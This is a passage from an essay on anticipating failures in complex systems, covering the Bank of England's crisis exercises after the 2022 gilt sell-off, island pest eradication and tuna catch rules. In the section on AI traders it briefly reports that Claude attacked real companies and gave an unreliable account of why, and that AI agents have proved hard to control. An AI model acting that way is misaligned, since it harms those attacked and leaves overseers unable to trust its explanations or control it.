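Health care offers better evidence that analysts can use STPA to look for problems in advance. For *System Safety within Laboratory Data Exchanges* (2023), Leveson, Thomas and two colleagues at MIT applied it to how American laboratories, hospitals and agencies order medical tests, process them and share the results. They interviewed fifty people and built a control structure from the answers. The two hazards were unacceptable patient care and loss of trust in laboratory data. The team found hundreds of unsafe actions and causal scenarios. Because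 oversight was split between agencies, nobody was clearly responsible for some data exchanges, and one of the team's twelve recommendations was to assign that responsibility. A similar 2025 MIT study of medical software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs found that feedback often came late or went unused.

These studies show that analysts can diagram a large institution without a disaster to guide them. They don't show that the diagrams prevented any harm, and the system was easier to study than a market. The people who ran it were willing to explain it, and a laboratory doesn't stop sending results because it hears that other laboratories might. Bear's lenders, by contrast, had good reason to stop lending before the others did. An analyst in 2006 could have asked each lender what would make it stop, but an honest answer would have depended partly on what that lender expected the others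 to do.

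## Asking financial firms how they would act in a crisis

In 2023 the Bank of England began asking banks, pension funds and other financial firms how they would act in the same imaginary crisis. It worked out how their combined responses would affect the market, then asked them again. It did this because of a real crisis in September 2022, when the price of British government bonds fell so fast that pension funds had to sell the bonds they relied on for safety.

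### How cautious pension funds became forced sellers

The British government borrows by selling bonds called gilts. A gilt pays fixed sums, so when its price falls, its yield (the annual return to someone who buys at that price) rises. Many pension funds have promised their members set pensions decades ahead. The cost of those promises in today's money rises and falls roughly with the price of long-dated gilts, so a fund with enough gilts is protected whichever way interest rates move. But many funds also wanted shares and other assets that might earn more, so they borrowed to buy gilts, often through specialised funds. This approach is called liability-driven investment (LDI), and the specialised funds are called LDI funds.

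Cunliffe, then a deputy governor of the Bank, explained the weakness of this approach in a letter to MPs (2022). Suppose that an LDI fund holds £100 of gilts and bought half of them with borrowed money. It has a cushion of £50, which is what would remain if it sold everything and repaid its debt. If gilt prices fall by 30%, as in Cunliffe's illustration, the gilts are worth £70 and the fund still owes £50, so the cushion shrinks to £20. To restore the original balance, the fund must either collect £15 from its pension fund investors to repay some debt, or sell £30 of gilts. If many LDI funds sell at once, the price falls again and they all have to sell more. A pension fund could face these demands for cash or forced sales even if its finances had improved, because the value of its pension promises had fallen by more than the value of its assets.

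In September 2022 gilt prices fell this far within days. The yield on long-dated gilts rose by about 0.2 percentage points on Thursday 22 September and by 0.3 points on Friday, when the government announced its plan for growth. On Monday the yield on 30-year gilts rose by another 0.5 points. Until that Monday, the biggest one-day rise in records going back to 2000 had been 0.29 points. LDI managers warned the Bank that they would have to sell large amounts of gilts if conditions got worse. Taken at face value, this implied sales of at least £50 billion, in a market that normally traded £12 billion a day.

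By Tuesday evening the yield had risen 0.67 points since that morning, and managers expected several funds to owe more than they owned. Those funds would probably have begun winding up the next day. The banks that had lent to them would then have taken the gilts and probably sold them too.

On Wednesday 28 September the Bank announced that it would buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day until 14 October. The 30-year yield fell by more than one percentage point that day. In its first six auctions the Bank bought only £3.7 billion of gilts. It expanded the operation on 10 and 11 October (Cunliffe, 2022). By the time the operation ended, the Bank had bought about £19 billion.

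This was the kind of accident Leveson describes, in which nothing broke. LDI funds kept their borrowing within limits, and banks prudently asked for more collateral as prices fell. But small pension funds, which shared "pooled" LDI funds with many others, could not send money quickly enough. The Bank had highlighted the borrowing in 2018, when it checked whether the pension schemes that used derivatives most could cope with a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates. In 2022 the 30-year yield rose by 1.6 percentage points in a few days. Cunliffe also confirmed to MPs that the Bank had not run stress tests on LDI funds, according to Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told*.

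### Fifty firms and an imaginary fortnight

The Bank of England launched its system-wide exploratory scenario in June 2023 to find out what happens when many types of financial firm respond to a shock together. A conventional stress test asks only whether each firm of one type would survive. According to the final report (Bank of England, 2024), around 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses. They accounted for over 60% of trading in gilts and over 90% of the liability-driven investment (LDI) market that used borrowing. The Bank's staff also talked to about 20 other firms, such as rating agencies and pension consultants.

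The Bank gave every participant the same scenario, which covered ten working days and specified about 40 prices and other market indicators. In the scenario, geopolitical tensions suddenly escalate. Gilt yields rise by 1.15 percentage points, and the extra interest that investors demand on company bonds rises by 1.3 points. Sovereign wealth funds announce they will hold less government debt, and a medium-sized hedge fund defaults.

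In the first round, which began in November 2023, funds and insurers calculated the damage to their business day by day, described what they would do and explained why. Banks described how they would treat these firms as clients. Each firm estimated how much collateral it would have to give other participants and how much it would receive. The Bank added up the answers, scaled them up to the whole market and compared what the firms expected of one another. In the second round, it told firms where those expectations had clashed, made the scenario more severe to reflect their first answers, and asked what they would do differently.

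The Bank of England asked lenders and borrowers how they would act in a crisis, which comes close to collecting the controllers' process models before a loss. An analyst who draws an arrow from a lender to a borrower usually has to guess what each believes about the other, but the Bank had accounts from both. Bear Stearns's regulator, by contrast, had assumed that lenders would keep lending against good collateral.

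### What the firms got wrong about each other

The most serious mismatch concerned repo, the short-term loans against securities on which Bear Stearns had also relied. More than half of the fund managers considered extra repo loans an option for meeting at least some urgent need for cash. Over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no bank in the exercise would have lent more. The banks had enough money but worried about which clients might fail. They would have renewed nearly all existing loans but would have lent more to fewer than one client in five.

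A second mismatch involved clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and take a deposit from each. The banks that deal with them directly had to predict how much those deposits would increase, and their median prediction was nine times the clearing houses' own. The banks erred on the safe side, but they did so by assuming that deposits would rise as much as in recent crises. The clearing houses' models already allowed for those crises, so the deposits they required barely changed. After some quiet years, the banks' method could produce a figure far too low.

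The combined answers also showed a shortage of buyers for company bonds. Many pension schemes had agreed in advance which assets their LDI managers would sell to raise cash, whatever the price. Investors who might have bought the bonds needed weeks or months to decide. About £3 billion of sell orders had no buyer, a gap that no single firm could have seen from its own books.

The firms' answers even revealed a part missing from the diagram. Pension funds expected to raise about £5 billion by withdrawing money from funds that hold asset-backed securities, which are bonds made from bundles of loans such as mortgages. The Bank had not chosen to focus on these securities.

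The gilt market did better in the scenario than in the 2022 crisis. Funds and insurers sold about £4.7 billion of gilts, compared with about £38 billion sold by LDI and pension funds in the first three weeks of the 2022 crisis. But only another £0.5 billion of sales of the longest-dated gilts would have used up the amount that banks were willing to hold without charging more.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

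People may not do what they said they would once they learn what the government plans or what a forecaster expects. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas explained why this is a problem for governments that use statistical models fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. He argued that the patterns in such data depend partly on what people expected policy to be, so a new policy can change those patterns. In one of his examples, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. If a government deliberately raised inflation to create jobs, firms and workers would come to expect the inflation, and the extra jobs would not last.

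The same could happen with gilts. Suppose the Bank measured how many gilts LDI funds sell when yields rise by one point, then promised to lend to any fund that ran short of cash. Funds that counted on those loans might keep smaller cushions, and the measurement would no longer predict how much they sell. The Bank was in fact preparing a facility to lend to pension funds, insurers and LDI funds in an emergency when it published its results.

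A forecast can change behaviour even when policy stays the same. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analysed this mathematically in *Performative Prediction*. As a simple case, suppose that a price will fall by 2 points anyway, plus half of whatever fall a forecaster announces, because some holders sell when they hear the forecast:

fall = 2 + 0.5 × announced fall

If the forecaster announces a fall of 2 points, the price falls by 3. Only an announcement of 4 points comes true, because 2 plus half of 4 is 4. A forecaster who starts by announcing no fall, and then always announces the latest result, gets closer and closer to 4. But if the holders' response lowers the price by one and a half times the announced fall, instead of half, each correction makes the next error larger.

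| Attempt | Announced fall, if people respond by half | Actual fall | Announced fall, if people respond by one and a half | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 9.5 | 16.25 |

With the stronger response, one forecast would still come true, but that forecast is a rise of 4 points, and repeated forecasts move away from it.

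Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast stable if it is the best one for the outcomes that follow from announcing it. They proved that repeated forecasting converges on a stable forecast if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the most outcomes can shift when the forecast shifts by one unit. On the curve that gives the penalty for a wrong forecast, γ is the minimum curvature, and β is the most the slope can change when the outcome or the forecast changes by one unit. With the common squared-error penalty, γ and β are equal in this example, so the process settles only when outcomes shift by less than the forecast does.

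An accurate forecast may also do more harm than an inaccurate one. If holders' reactions add half the forecast fall to the actual one, accurately forecasting a 4-point fall leads to twice the fall that would follow a forecast of no fall. A central bank that wanted the smallest fall would be tempted to publish a false forecast. If holders noticed, they would stop responding as they had before, which is the problem Lucas described.

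Announcements can calm a market too. Cunliffe thought the Bank had needed to buy so few gilts in its first auctions partly because investors believed it would buy more if necessary. In Bear Stearns's last week, by contrast, the Federal Reserve's announcement of support made investors more nervous. An analyst could draw both announcements as an arrow from a central bank to a market, labelled "announce support", but the diagram would not show which one would help.

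### How far asking helps

Lucas's objection applies most strongly to models that extrapolate from past behaviour. The Bank asked firms how they would act in a situation that hadn't happened, and why. Their reasons may last longer than the behaviour they explain. If a pension scheme has told its manager to sell certain bonds whenever cash runs short, the manager will probably do so in a new kind of crisis too, at least until the scheme changes the instruction.

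The second round roughly tested whether the answers would settle. When the Bank told firms that company bond prices had fallen further, insurers and pension schemes bought more, and sell orders without a buyer dropped from about £3 billion to about £2 billion. The Bank found no evidence of a spiral like the one in 2022. This suggests that people would respond less than one for one, at least in that market and after that shock. But two rounds were too few to find a price at which every seller had a buyer.

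The answers also went out of date before the Bank published its report. When the exercise began, hedge funds as a group were lending cash in the gilt repo market. A year later they were borrowing about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that a similar shock in October 2024, combined with a 10% cut in repo lending to hedge funds, could lead them to sell up to £5 billion more gilts, which would more than double the sales in the scenario.

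Another weakness is that most of the invited firms were large, whereas small pension schemes in pooled funds had been at the centre of the 2022 crisis. The Bank estimated how other pension schemes would react from regulators' data and conversations with the industry, and called this a key judgement. Most banks said they would favour their larger and preferred clients when credit was tight, so the firms missing from the exercise were among the most likely to lose their loans.

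Firms may also act differently from what they told the Bank. The Bank warns that bankers facing a real crisis might be more cautious about buying bonds than they were on paper. To discourage flattering answers, it made clear that it was not testing individual firms, but firms still know that their regulators will read what they write. The people who write the answers may also not be the people who trade.

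Events in 2026 partly tested the exercise's findings. War in the Middle East pushed up energy prices and gilt yields, and hedge funds amplified the moves in yields by cutting their borrowing. According to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the market coped because repo lending kept working, and partly because LDI funds and money market funds had become more resilient. This fits the exercise's findings that repo was central and that hedge funds had become a bigger risk. But the shock was different from the one in the exercise, and agreement on the general picture doesn't show that individual firms did what they had said they would. Comparing each firm's answers with its trades would be a better test.

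The Bank is now trying the method on a system it knows less about. Its second exercise covers private equity funds, which buy whole companies, and private credit funds, which lend to companies directly. Companies owned by private equity employ more than two million people in Britain. Participation is voluntary, and The Business Times' *BOE unveils doomsday scenario for private markets stress test* (2026) reports that 46 firms agreed to take part. In *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026), the Bank of England asks them about a five-year global recession. In this scenario, share prices fall by 35% and the British economy shrinks by 4%, according to the Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026).

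Firms can change their managers, strategies and lenders within five years, so their answers about that period will probably be less reliable than answers about a fortnight. Lyon (2026) reports in *Private credit firms draft in City advisers to help with 'meltdown' stress* that the Bank has also let participants bring in outside advisers. Advisers may improve the calculations, but they won't make the decisions in a crisis. The Bank expects to publish its final report in early 2027.

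Using this method on a real plan could also reveal the plan to the firms being asked. The Bank's scenario was imaginary, so nobody could profit from knowing it. But if a reviewer asked grain importers how they would react to large government purchases, the importers would learn that the government might be about to buy, and they could buy first and push up the price. The reviewer could hide the real plan among several invented ones, though this would mean more work for the importers and might not fool them.

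### Traders that can be replaced overnight

Asking firms how they would act is less useful if an AI system will make the decisions and the firm can replace that system after answering. The Bank of England has quickly become more concerned about AI in markets. In 2025 it warned that AI could lead firms to act alike, according to GlobalCapital's *Bank of England highlights risks of AI, but keeps being 'reactive'*. Parliament's Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She told the committee that the Bank was working with foreign counterparts on how AI agents might affect trading. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank's tests would focus on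 herding, in which many traders sell together and deepen a fall.

In June Breeden went further, telling central bankers in Portugal that regulators had not designed their frameworks for autonomous agents and that having a person check everything an agent does was probably unrealistic, as FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports. She warned of agents that all respond to the same signal in the same way at the same moment, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). The Bank is experimenting with simulated traders to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding, and Computer Weekly reports that it is also considering market-wide halts.

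Hedge funds took a year to turn from lenders into borrowers, but a firm could install a new trading model overnight. If many firms use the same supplier, one update could change how they all behave at once. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warns that common technologies and providers are tying the financial system more closely together, and that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, individually and in groups.

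The firm may also be unable to say why its AI would act in a certain way. In the Bank's first exercise, people explained the reasons for their decisions, but Anthropic found that Claude's own account of its beliefs was a poor guide to why it had attacked real companies. But a firm can run an AI trader through the same imaginary crisis a thousand times, which it could not do with its staff. Regulators could ask for the results of those runs instead of a written answer, and require the firm to repeat them whenever it changes the model. Each firm would still have to make assumptions about how other firms' traders behave, so the Bank would have to combine the results and send them back to the firms for another round, as it did with the human answers.

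## Removing cats from Macquarie Island

The Bank of England could ask firms how they would react to a shock, but ecologists who plan to remove a species from an island have to use counts, diets and old records to infer how the other species will react. An island does at least have an obvious boundary. Macquarie Island, part of the Australian state of Tasmania, is 34 km long and lies in the Southern Ocean, about halfway between New Zealand and Antarctica. Its only introduced mammals were cats, rabbits, rats and mice. Yet after wildlife managers removed the cats, the rabbits multiplied and stripped much of the island bare, and ecologists still disagree about why.

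### From cats to bare hillsides

Cats reached the island in the early nineteenth century, and rabbits were introduced about sixty years later as food for sealers. In the 1970s the cats were killing an estimated 60,000 seabirds a year, according to *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic* (Springer, 2016). The rabbits were eating the vegetation, and in late 1978 managers released Myxoma, a virus that causes a deadly rabbit disease. Rabbit numbers fell from about 355,000 in 1977 to between 20,000 and 30,000 within ten years, and the plants grew back. The virus did not persist well on the island, so managers released more of it almost every year.

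The Tasmania Parks and Wildlife Service began a project to eradicate the cats in 1998 and removed the last one in 2000. Rabbit numbers had started to rise slowly in the late 1990s, and by late 2005 they had reached about 220,000. Satellite images showed changes to the vegetation on nearly 40% of the island, and moderate to severe changes on almost 20%, according to Innovations Report's *While the cat's away*. Bare slopes eroded, and one landslide killed hundreds of king penguins, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Macquarie Island’s astounding recovery, ten years on from rats, mice and rabbits*.

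In 2007 the Tasmanian and Australian governments committed A$24.7 million to removing the rabbits, rats and mice together. Bad weather ended the first attempt in 2010, after helicopters had spread poisoned bait over about 8% of the island. The abandoned attempt accidentally served as a small trial, because it showed that seabirds died after scavenging on the poisoned animals. Before trying again in 2011, the team released a second rabbit virus, which killed an estimated 80–90% of the rabbits and so left fewer poisoned carcasses for the birds to eat. Searchers found 0.93 carcasses per baited hectare in 2010 and 0.11 in 2011, although they searched harder the second time.

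Hunters with dogs found only 13 rabbits that had survived or been born since. In 2014, after two years with no sign of a rabbit or rodent, the managers declared the island free of both. The vegetation has recovered strongly.

### Two explanations for the rabbits

The *Journal of Applied Ecology* published the dispute about the cause in 2009. Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, blamed the loss of the cats. They described a trophic cascade, in which a change near the top of a food chain affects the levels below it. Fewer cats led to more rabbits, which left fewer plants. They concluded that anyone planning such a removal must allow for its indirect effects or face large costs later.

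Dowding, Murphy and colleagues answered in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island* that the loss of the cats was at most one of four causes. The others were a shortage of virus, plentiful food after twenty years of regrowth, and variations in climate. Supplies of the virus became irregular in 1999. The laboratory produced its last batch in October 2000, with an expiry date of April 2002, and staff used the remaining stock on smaller and smaller areas until it ran out in 2006.

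Cats had also failed to hold the rabbits back before. Rabbits established themselves after cats had been on the island for about sixty years, and they were abundant in the 1970s, when cats were still plentiful. Dowding and colleagues also criticised the statistics. Bergstrom's team had recorded the virus only as present or absent, so a year with a few expired doses counted the same as a year with a full supply. When the data included the years before the virus arrived, cats were a significant predictor of rabbit numbers only if the model omitted the virus.

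In their reply, *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, Bergstrom and colleagues argued that the early cats had had plenty of seabirds to eat, whereas by 1997 rabbits were their only major food. They also ran the analysis again with better data on the virus. Staff had spread it by shooting rabbits with air-gun pellets soaked in it, and the parks service had records of how many they hit each year. The new analysis treated the virus as almost useless after 2002. It still attributed about 20,000 extra rabbits to the loss of the cats on one set of counts, and about 40,000 on another. The virus had a small effect on the first set and no significant effect on the second. (These figures are not comparable with the peak of 220,000, a later estimate that corrects for rabbits that observers with binoculars miss. A thermal camera picks up more than twice as many.)

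The reply addresses the complaint about how the virus was recorded, but it doesn't separate the two causes. The cats and the virus supply disappeared at almost the same time, and Bergstrom and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data from a period with neither, so they couldn't estimate how the two interacted. Dowding and colleagues suggest that the virus may have helped the cats, because the disease blinds rabbits and blind rabbits are easier to catch. If so, there may be no correct way to say how much each loss contributed, because each control depended partly on the other.

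Later accounts still disagree about the causes. In 2016, Springer, who had worked on the response to Bergstrom and was employed by the agency that removed the cats, still considered the virus and the regrowth more important than the loss of the cats. A Threatened Species Recovery Hub (2017) article listed the loss of the cats, the weaker virus and the regrowth as joint causes. These experts disagreed even though they had decades of rabbit counts and knew the outcome, so a reviewer who asks for a diagram before a plan begins should expect even less agreement.

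Both sides agreed that the cats had to be removed. Grey petrels were breeding on the island again by May 2000, after an absence of more than eighty years. Dowding and colleagues also disputed that the later eradication of rabbits and rodents was a cost of removing the cats, because managers had intended since 1991 to deal with those animals once they had a suitable technique. When managers decided to remove the cats, nobody knew how to clear rabbits and rodents from an island that size.

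### The laboratory outside the boundary

STPA could have improved the plan even if the scientific argument remained unsettled. The 1996 plan to remove the cats set aside money for the virus and made rabbit control part of the project. An analyst who drew an arrow labelled "release virus" from the parks service to the rabbits would have had to ask why the service might fail to release it. One obvious reason is that the supplier might stop making the virus.

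The laboratory that supplied the virus was in Australia, far outside the island's natural boundary. Like the partner that built Anthropic's security tests, it belonged in the diagram because a safeguard depended on it. Dowding and colleagues say nobody knew when the cat project began that the virus would become unavailable. But supplies first faltered in early 1999, when there were still cats on the island. A reviewer could have required a secure supply, or another way to control rabbits, before the last cats were killed. That condition would have made sense however many rabbits the cats were eating.

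Delay would also have done harm, because the remaining cats would have kept killing seabirds. The managers did recognise in their 1996 plan that rabbits might increase. But Bergstrom and colleagues found only one sentence saying so, and they think managers who expected a large increase would have put much more effort into other ways of controlling rabbits as soon as they learned that production of the virus would end.

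### Signs without sizes

The laboratory was easy to add to the diagram, but the animals were harder to model. Opening the valve in the small reactor always lowers the pressure, whereas removing a predator can help or harm another species, depending on how strongly the animals affect one another. Ecologists seldom know how strong these effects are.

Qualitative modelling can be done without knowing how strong the links between species are. The analyst draws the species as a network and marks each link with a plus or a minus sign. Cats reduce rabbits and rabbits reduce plants, so both links are negative. Multiplying the two signs gives a plus, which means that more cats lead to more plants and that removing the cats harms the plants. If every chain between two species gives the same sign, the prediction holds whatever the strengths of the links. If the chains disagree, the answer depends on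 which are stronger.

An invented example shows how easily this happens. Suppose that cats eat both rabbits and rats, and that rabbits compete with rats for food. Removing one unit of cats raises rabbits by 0.8. Rats gain 0.3 because fewer cats are hunting them, but they lose *d* for each unit by which the rabbits increase, where *d* is the strength of the competition:

change in rats = 0.3 − *d* × 0.8

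| Strength of competition (*d*) | Gain from fewer cats | Loss to extra rabbits | Change in rats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.16 | +0.14 |
| 0.375 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 | −0.18 |

The same diagram, with the same signs, gives opposite answers. If rats eat the eggs of a rare bird, removing the cats could save the bird or wipe it out. The diagram is still useful because it shows the need to measure competition between rabbits and rats, but nobody could approve the plan based on the diagram alone.

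Raymond, McInnes and colleagues (2011), in *Qualitative modelling of invasive species eradication on subantarctic Macquarie Island*, applied the method to the removal of the island's rabbits, rats and mice while that project was under way. They found that it can sometimes give consistent results even when the interactions are very uncertain. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Subantarctic islands in the spotlight*, the modelling supported the recovery that managers hoped for. ACAP, an international body that protects albatrosses and petrels, reports in *Modelling the Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project* that the modelling also identified a risk. Removing all three species might allow redpolls and starlings, non-native birds that had reached the island by themselves, to increase and affect its invertebrates and plants.

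A warning like that is probably the best use of the method, because it gives managers something to watch for. The vegetation did recover, but this was easy to predict because fenced plots on the island had already shown that plants regrow quickly once rabbits stop grazing.

### Trying many strengths at once

If nobody knows the strengths, an analyst can try many combinations and see how often they lead to the same result. This is ensemble ecosystem modelling, which Vollert, Drovandi and Adams (2024), in *Unlocking ensemble ecosystem modelling for large and complex networks*, describe as an extension of qualitative modelling. It usually relies on the Lotka-Volterra equations, a standard description of how populations affect one another. For rabbits, the equation might be:

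growth per rabbit = *r* + *a* × rabbits + *b* × cats + *c* × rats

*r* is how fast rabbits would multiply if nothing held them back. The other letters give the effect that one more rabbit, cat or rat would have on each rabbit. On Macquarie Island *b* would be negative because cats eat rabbits. Every other species has an equation of the same form.

The computer draws random values for all these letters, keeping the signs that ecologists know. It then applies two filters. The first is feasibility, which requires a steady state in which every species survives. If *r* now stands for the list of growth rates and *A* for the table of interaction strengths, the steady populations are −*A*⁻¹*r*, and all of them must be above zero. The second is stability, which requires the populations to return to that state after a small disturbance. The analyst repeats this until enough models have passed both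 filters, then runs each one with and without the planned action and counts the models in which a species increases.

Very few draws pass both filters. Vollert and colleagues cite a 15-species network in which fewer than one in a million did. They developed a faster search method that cut the time for one case from 108 days to six hours and gave equivalent results.

A faster search doesn't make the coexistence and stability assumptions true. The same three researchers argue in *Ecosystem knowledge should replace coexistence and stability assumptions in ecological network modelling* (2024) that modellers should instead use what they know about a particular ecosystem. On Macquarie Island, the rabbit population varied threefold between 1956 and 1978, and cats had helped to wipe out two native land birds. Models in which all the species coexist in a stable balance would understate how much the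 island's ecosystem changed.

An ensemble's percentages can also mislead. If the analyst in the invented example draws *d* evenly between 0 and 1, rats increase in 37.5% of the models. Drawing it between 0 and 0.5 raises the figure to 75%. Neither number is evidence about rats, because the difference comes entirely from the range the analyst chose.

### A test in 110 tiny ecosystems

Better data might narrow the range. In *Informing management decisions for ecological networks*, Adams, Sisson and colleagues (2020) fitted models to records of population changes over time and concluded that such models can help managers even when they remain uncertain. But in earlier tests of this approach, researchers often used simulated data generated by the same equations they then fitted. Such tests are easier to pass because the model is certain to have the right form.

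*Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions* (Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues, 2024) instead used data from living organisms, in 110 laboratory microcosms that each contained three to five species of single-celled water creatures. *Ecology Letters* published a later version in 2025. Researchers had controlled the conditions for 19 days and estimated the population of each species daily from video. Conservation managers almost never have records this good. They usually count only some species and rely on indirect signs, such as how many animals they trap.

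For each microcosm, Botelho and colleagues searched for sets of values that made the Lotka-Volterra equations fit the record. The equations need 15 values even for three species, and 35 for five. The researchers kept 500 models per microcosm that fitted about equally well, then tested them in three ways.

First, they fitted models to the first 18 days and predicted day 19. In every microcosm, each of the 50 best models missed the true number for at least one species by more than 25%. Assuming no change from day 18 worked about as well.

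They then simulated a conservation measure by reducing the population of one species in each model and following the others for three more days. They called a prediction unambiguous if at least 85% of the models gave the same result for whether another species' population would end up larger or smaller than without the measure. For 91% of the simulated measures, the results fell below that threshold.

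Finally, they checked whether the models agreed on how each pair of species interacted, for example as competitors or as predator and prey. The models agreed on fewer than 1% of the interactions. Models that fitted the same record equally well could describe quite different ecosystems. This undermines a common safety check, in which a modeller slightly varies the values in the best-fitting model, because the true values may be far from those.

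The second test is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Nobody reduced a species' numbers in the microcosms, so the 91% measures how often the models disagreed, not how often they were wrong. Which species ate which also had to be inferred from the data, whereas ecologists on Macquarie Island knew from the cats' diet that they ate rabbits. Knowing the signs of the interactions would rule out many of the competing models, but some predictions would still conflict. In the invented example, the rats can increase or decrease even when every sign is known.

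### Does the result apply to better models?

Woodstock and Harris (2025), in *Ecosystem Models Can Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions*, objected that one experiment with simple equations was not enough to reject a whole class of models. In those equations, the amount a predator eats rises in proportion to the amount of prey, without limit, whereas real predators get full and prey hide. Models used in fisheries include such effects, and some modellers deliberately keep only the few species that matter to a decision. American fisheries managers have used ecosystem models, after review by independent experts, to help set catch limits for menhaden, a small fish that larger fish eat. They have also used such models to account for the effect of toxic algae on a species of grouper.

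Botelho, Jeynes-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Ecosystem Models Cannot Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions*, answered in October that they had never claimed all ecosystem models were unreliable, though their title suggests a broader claim than the one they defended. They had also tried several obvious remedies, including a penalty for overfitting and equations with more complicated interactions, but none had helped. They doubted that extra realism would solve the problem, because it adds unknown values to estimate. But they accepted that their equations might have had the wrong form.

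Woodstock and Harris are right that the experiment doesn't show that prediction is impossible. Their fisheries examples are good evidence that a model built for one decision can help people make it. But those models concern fish that managers have studied closely, and a reviewer will rarely have such a model for a new plan. Whoever proposes the plan should therefore have to show that the model has predicted something it was not fitted to. A close fit to past data is not enough, since hundreds of conflicting models closely fitted the data from the microcosms.

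Even a good forecasting record doesn't guarantee good decisions. *The Forecast Trap* (2022) uses classic fisheries examples to show that choosing the model with the most accurate forecasts can lead to fewer fish or lower earnings, while the accurate forecasts make the manager more confident. The paper recommends keeping a broader set of models in use.

Botelho and colleagues suggest that conservation managers might do better to limit risk and keep their options open than to seek accurate predictions. On Macquarie Island, that could have meant securing a supply of the virus before removing the cats. Managers of the southern bluefin tuna fishery took this approach when they tested one rule for setting catches against many different models.

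## Setting catch limits for southern bluefin tuna

The countries that fish for southern bluefin tuna argued for about a decade over the state of the stock. They broke the deadlock by choosing a rule for setting catches that performed acceptably in many rival models, so nobody had to prove which model was right.

Southern bluefin tuna can live for 40 years, range across the southern oceans and spawn only in the Indian Ocean south of Java. By 1960 fleets were catching nearly 80,000 tonnes a year. In 1990, after steep quota cuts, they reported catching about 14,000 tonnes. Australia, Japan and New Zealand set up the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) in 1993 to agree on a total catch and divide it among its members.

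CCSBT's scientists could not agree on how many fish were left or how fast they could recover. They were also unsure how many died naturally. According to *Southern Bluefin Tuna (STN)*, a New Zealand government report from 2007, early models assumed that about 18% of the fish die naturally each year, but tagging suggested that the rate might be as high as 33% for the youngest fish. Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues (2010), in *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna*, blame such uncertainties for CCSBT's long struggle to agree on a catch limit. In 1998 and 1999, Japan raised its catch without the other members' consent, for what it called experimental fishing.

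In 2002 CCSBT began to develop a management procedure, a rule agreed in advance that turns new monitoring data into a catch limit.

### Testing a rule on simulated fish

Scientists choose such a rule by management strategy evaluation. They start with a set of rival models, each describing both the fish and the fishery. For skipjack tuna, for example, ICCAT (2024), the body that manages Atlantic tunas, combines three assumptions about how many young the adults produce with three about how the fish grow and die, which makes nine models.

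The computer assumes that one model is correct and generates the data managers would then collect, including errors like those in real surveys. The candidate rule sets a catch using only these data. The computer removes that catch from the simulated stock, moves on to the next year and repeats the process over several decades. It then reruns the simulation with new random errors, and with each of the other models. The scientists then count how often the rule achieved the managers' goals.

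In an invented example, a stock of 100 units grows by either 15% or 5% a year before fishing, and nobody knows which. One candidate rule is to catch 10 units every year. The other starts at 10, then raises the catch by 10% whenever the yearly survey is higher than the last one and cuts it by 30% whenever it is lower. If the surveys are accurate, these are the results after five years:

| True growth | Rule | Stock left | Total catch |
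|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Fixed catch | 134 | 50 |
| 15% | Catch follows the survey | 121 | 61 |
| 5% | Fixed catch | 72 | 50 |
| 5% | Catch follows the survey | 95 | 29 |

The second rule allows more fishing if the stock grows quickly and protects the fish if it grows slowly, although it contains no estimate of growth. But if the stock grows slowly and the second survey is 10% too high, the rule raises the catch when it should cut it. Later surveys correct this, but the stock ends at 85 instead of 95. A single run is weak evidence, because the result depends on when such errors happen.

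CCSBT used many models to compare rules, whereas ensemble ecosystem modelling uses many models to forecast the effects of an action. Comparing rules can also show managers that they have chosen a poor goal. CCSBT's *Adoption of a new Management Procedure* reports that in 2018 scientists tested several targets for rebuilding the stock by 2035. They dropped the target of 40% of the stock's original size, which would have required large cuts in the catch. They also dropped the 25% target, under which catches would first have risen far above their level at the time and then had to fall sharply.

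### The Bali and Cape Town procedures

CCSBT has used two procedures, each named after the place where it was agreed. Both set the limit for three years at a time, and any change must be between 100 and 3,000 tonnes.

| | Bali Procedure | Cape Town Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 2011 | 2019 |
| Target | A 70% probability of reaching 20% of the original spawning stock by 2035 | A 50% probability of reaching 30% by 2035, and still at least a 70% probability of reaching 20% |
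| Inputs | Catch rates of Japanese longline boats; an aerial survey of young fish | Catch rates of Japanese longline boats; gene-tagging of two-year-olds; close-kin data on adults |
| Estimated stock at the time | 3–7% of the original | About 13% of the original |

For gene-tagging, scientists take a small tissue sample from each of several thousand two-year-old fish and release them alive. A year later they sample the commercial catch of three-year-olds and look for matching DNA. If they tagged *T* fish, sampled *S* from the catch and found *R* matches, they estimate that there were *T* × *S* / *R* two-year-olds at the time of tagging. For 2017, the estimate was 6,480 × 11,932 / 67, or about 1.15 million. Close-kin analysis similarly estimates the number of adults from how often two samples come from a parent and its offspring, or from half-siblings. The more adults there are, the less likely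 such pairs are.

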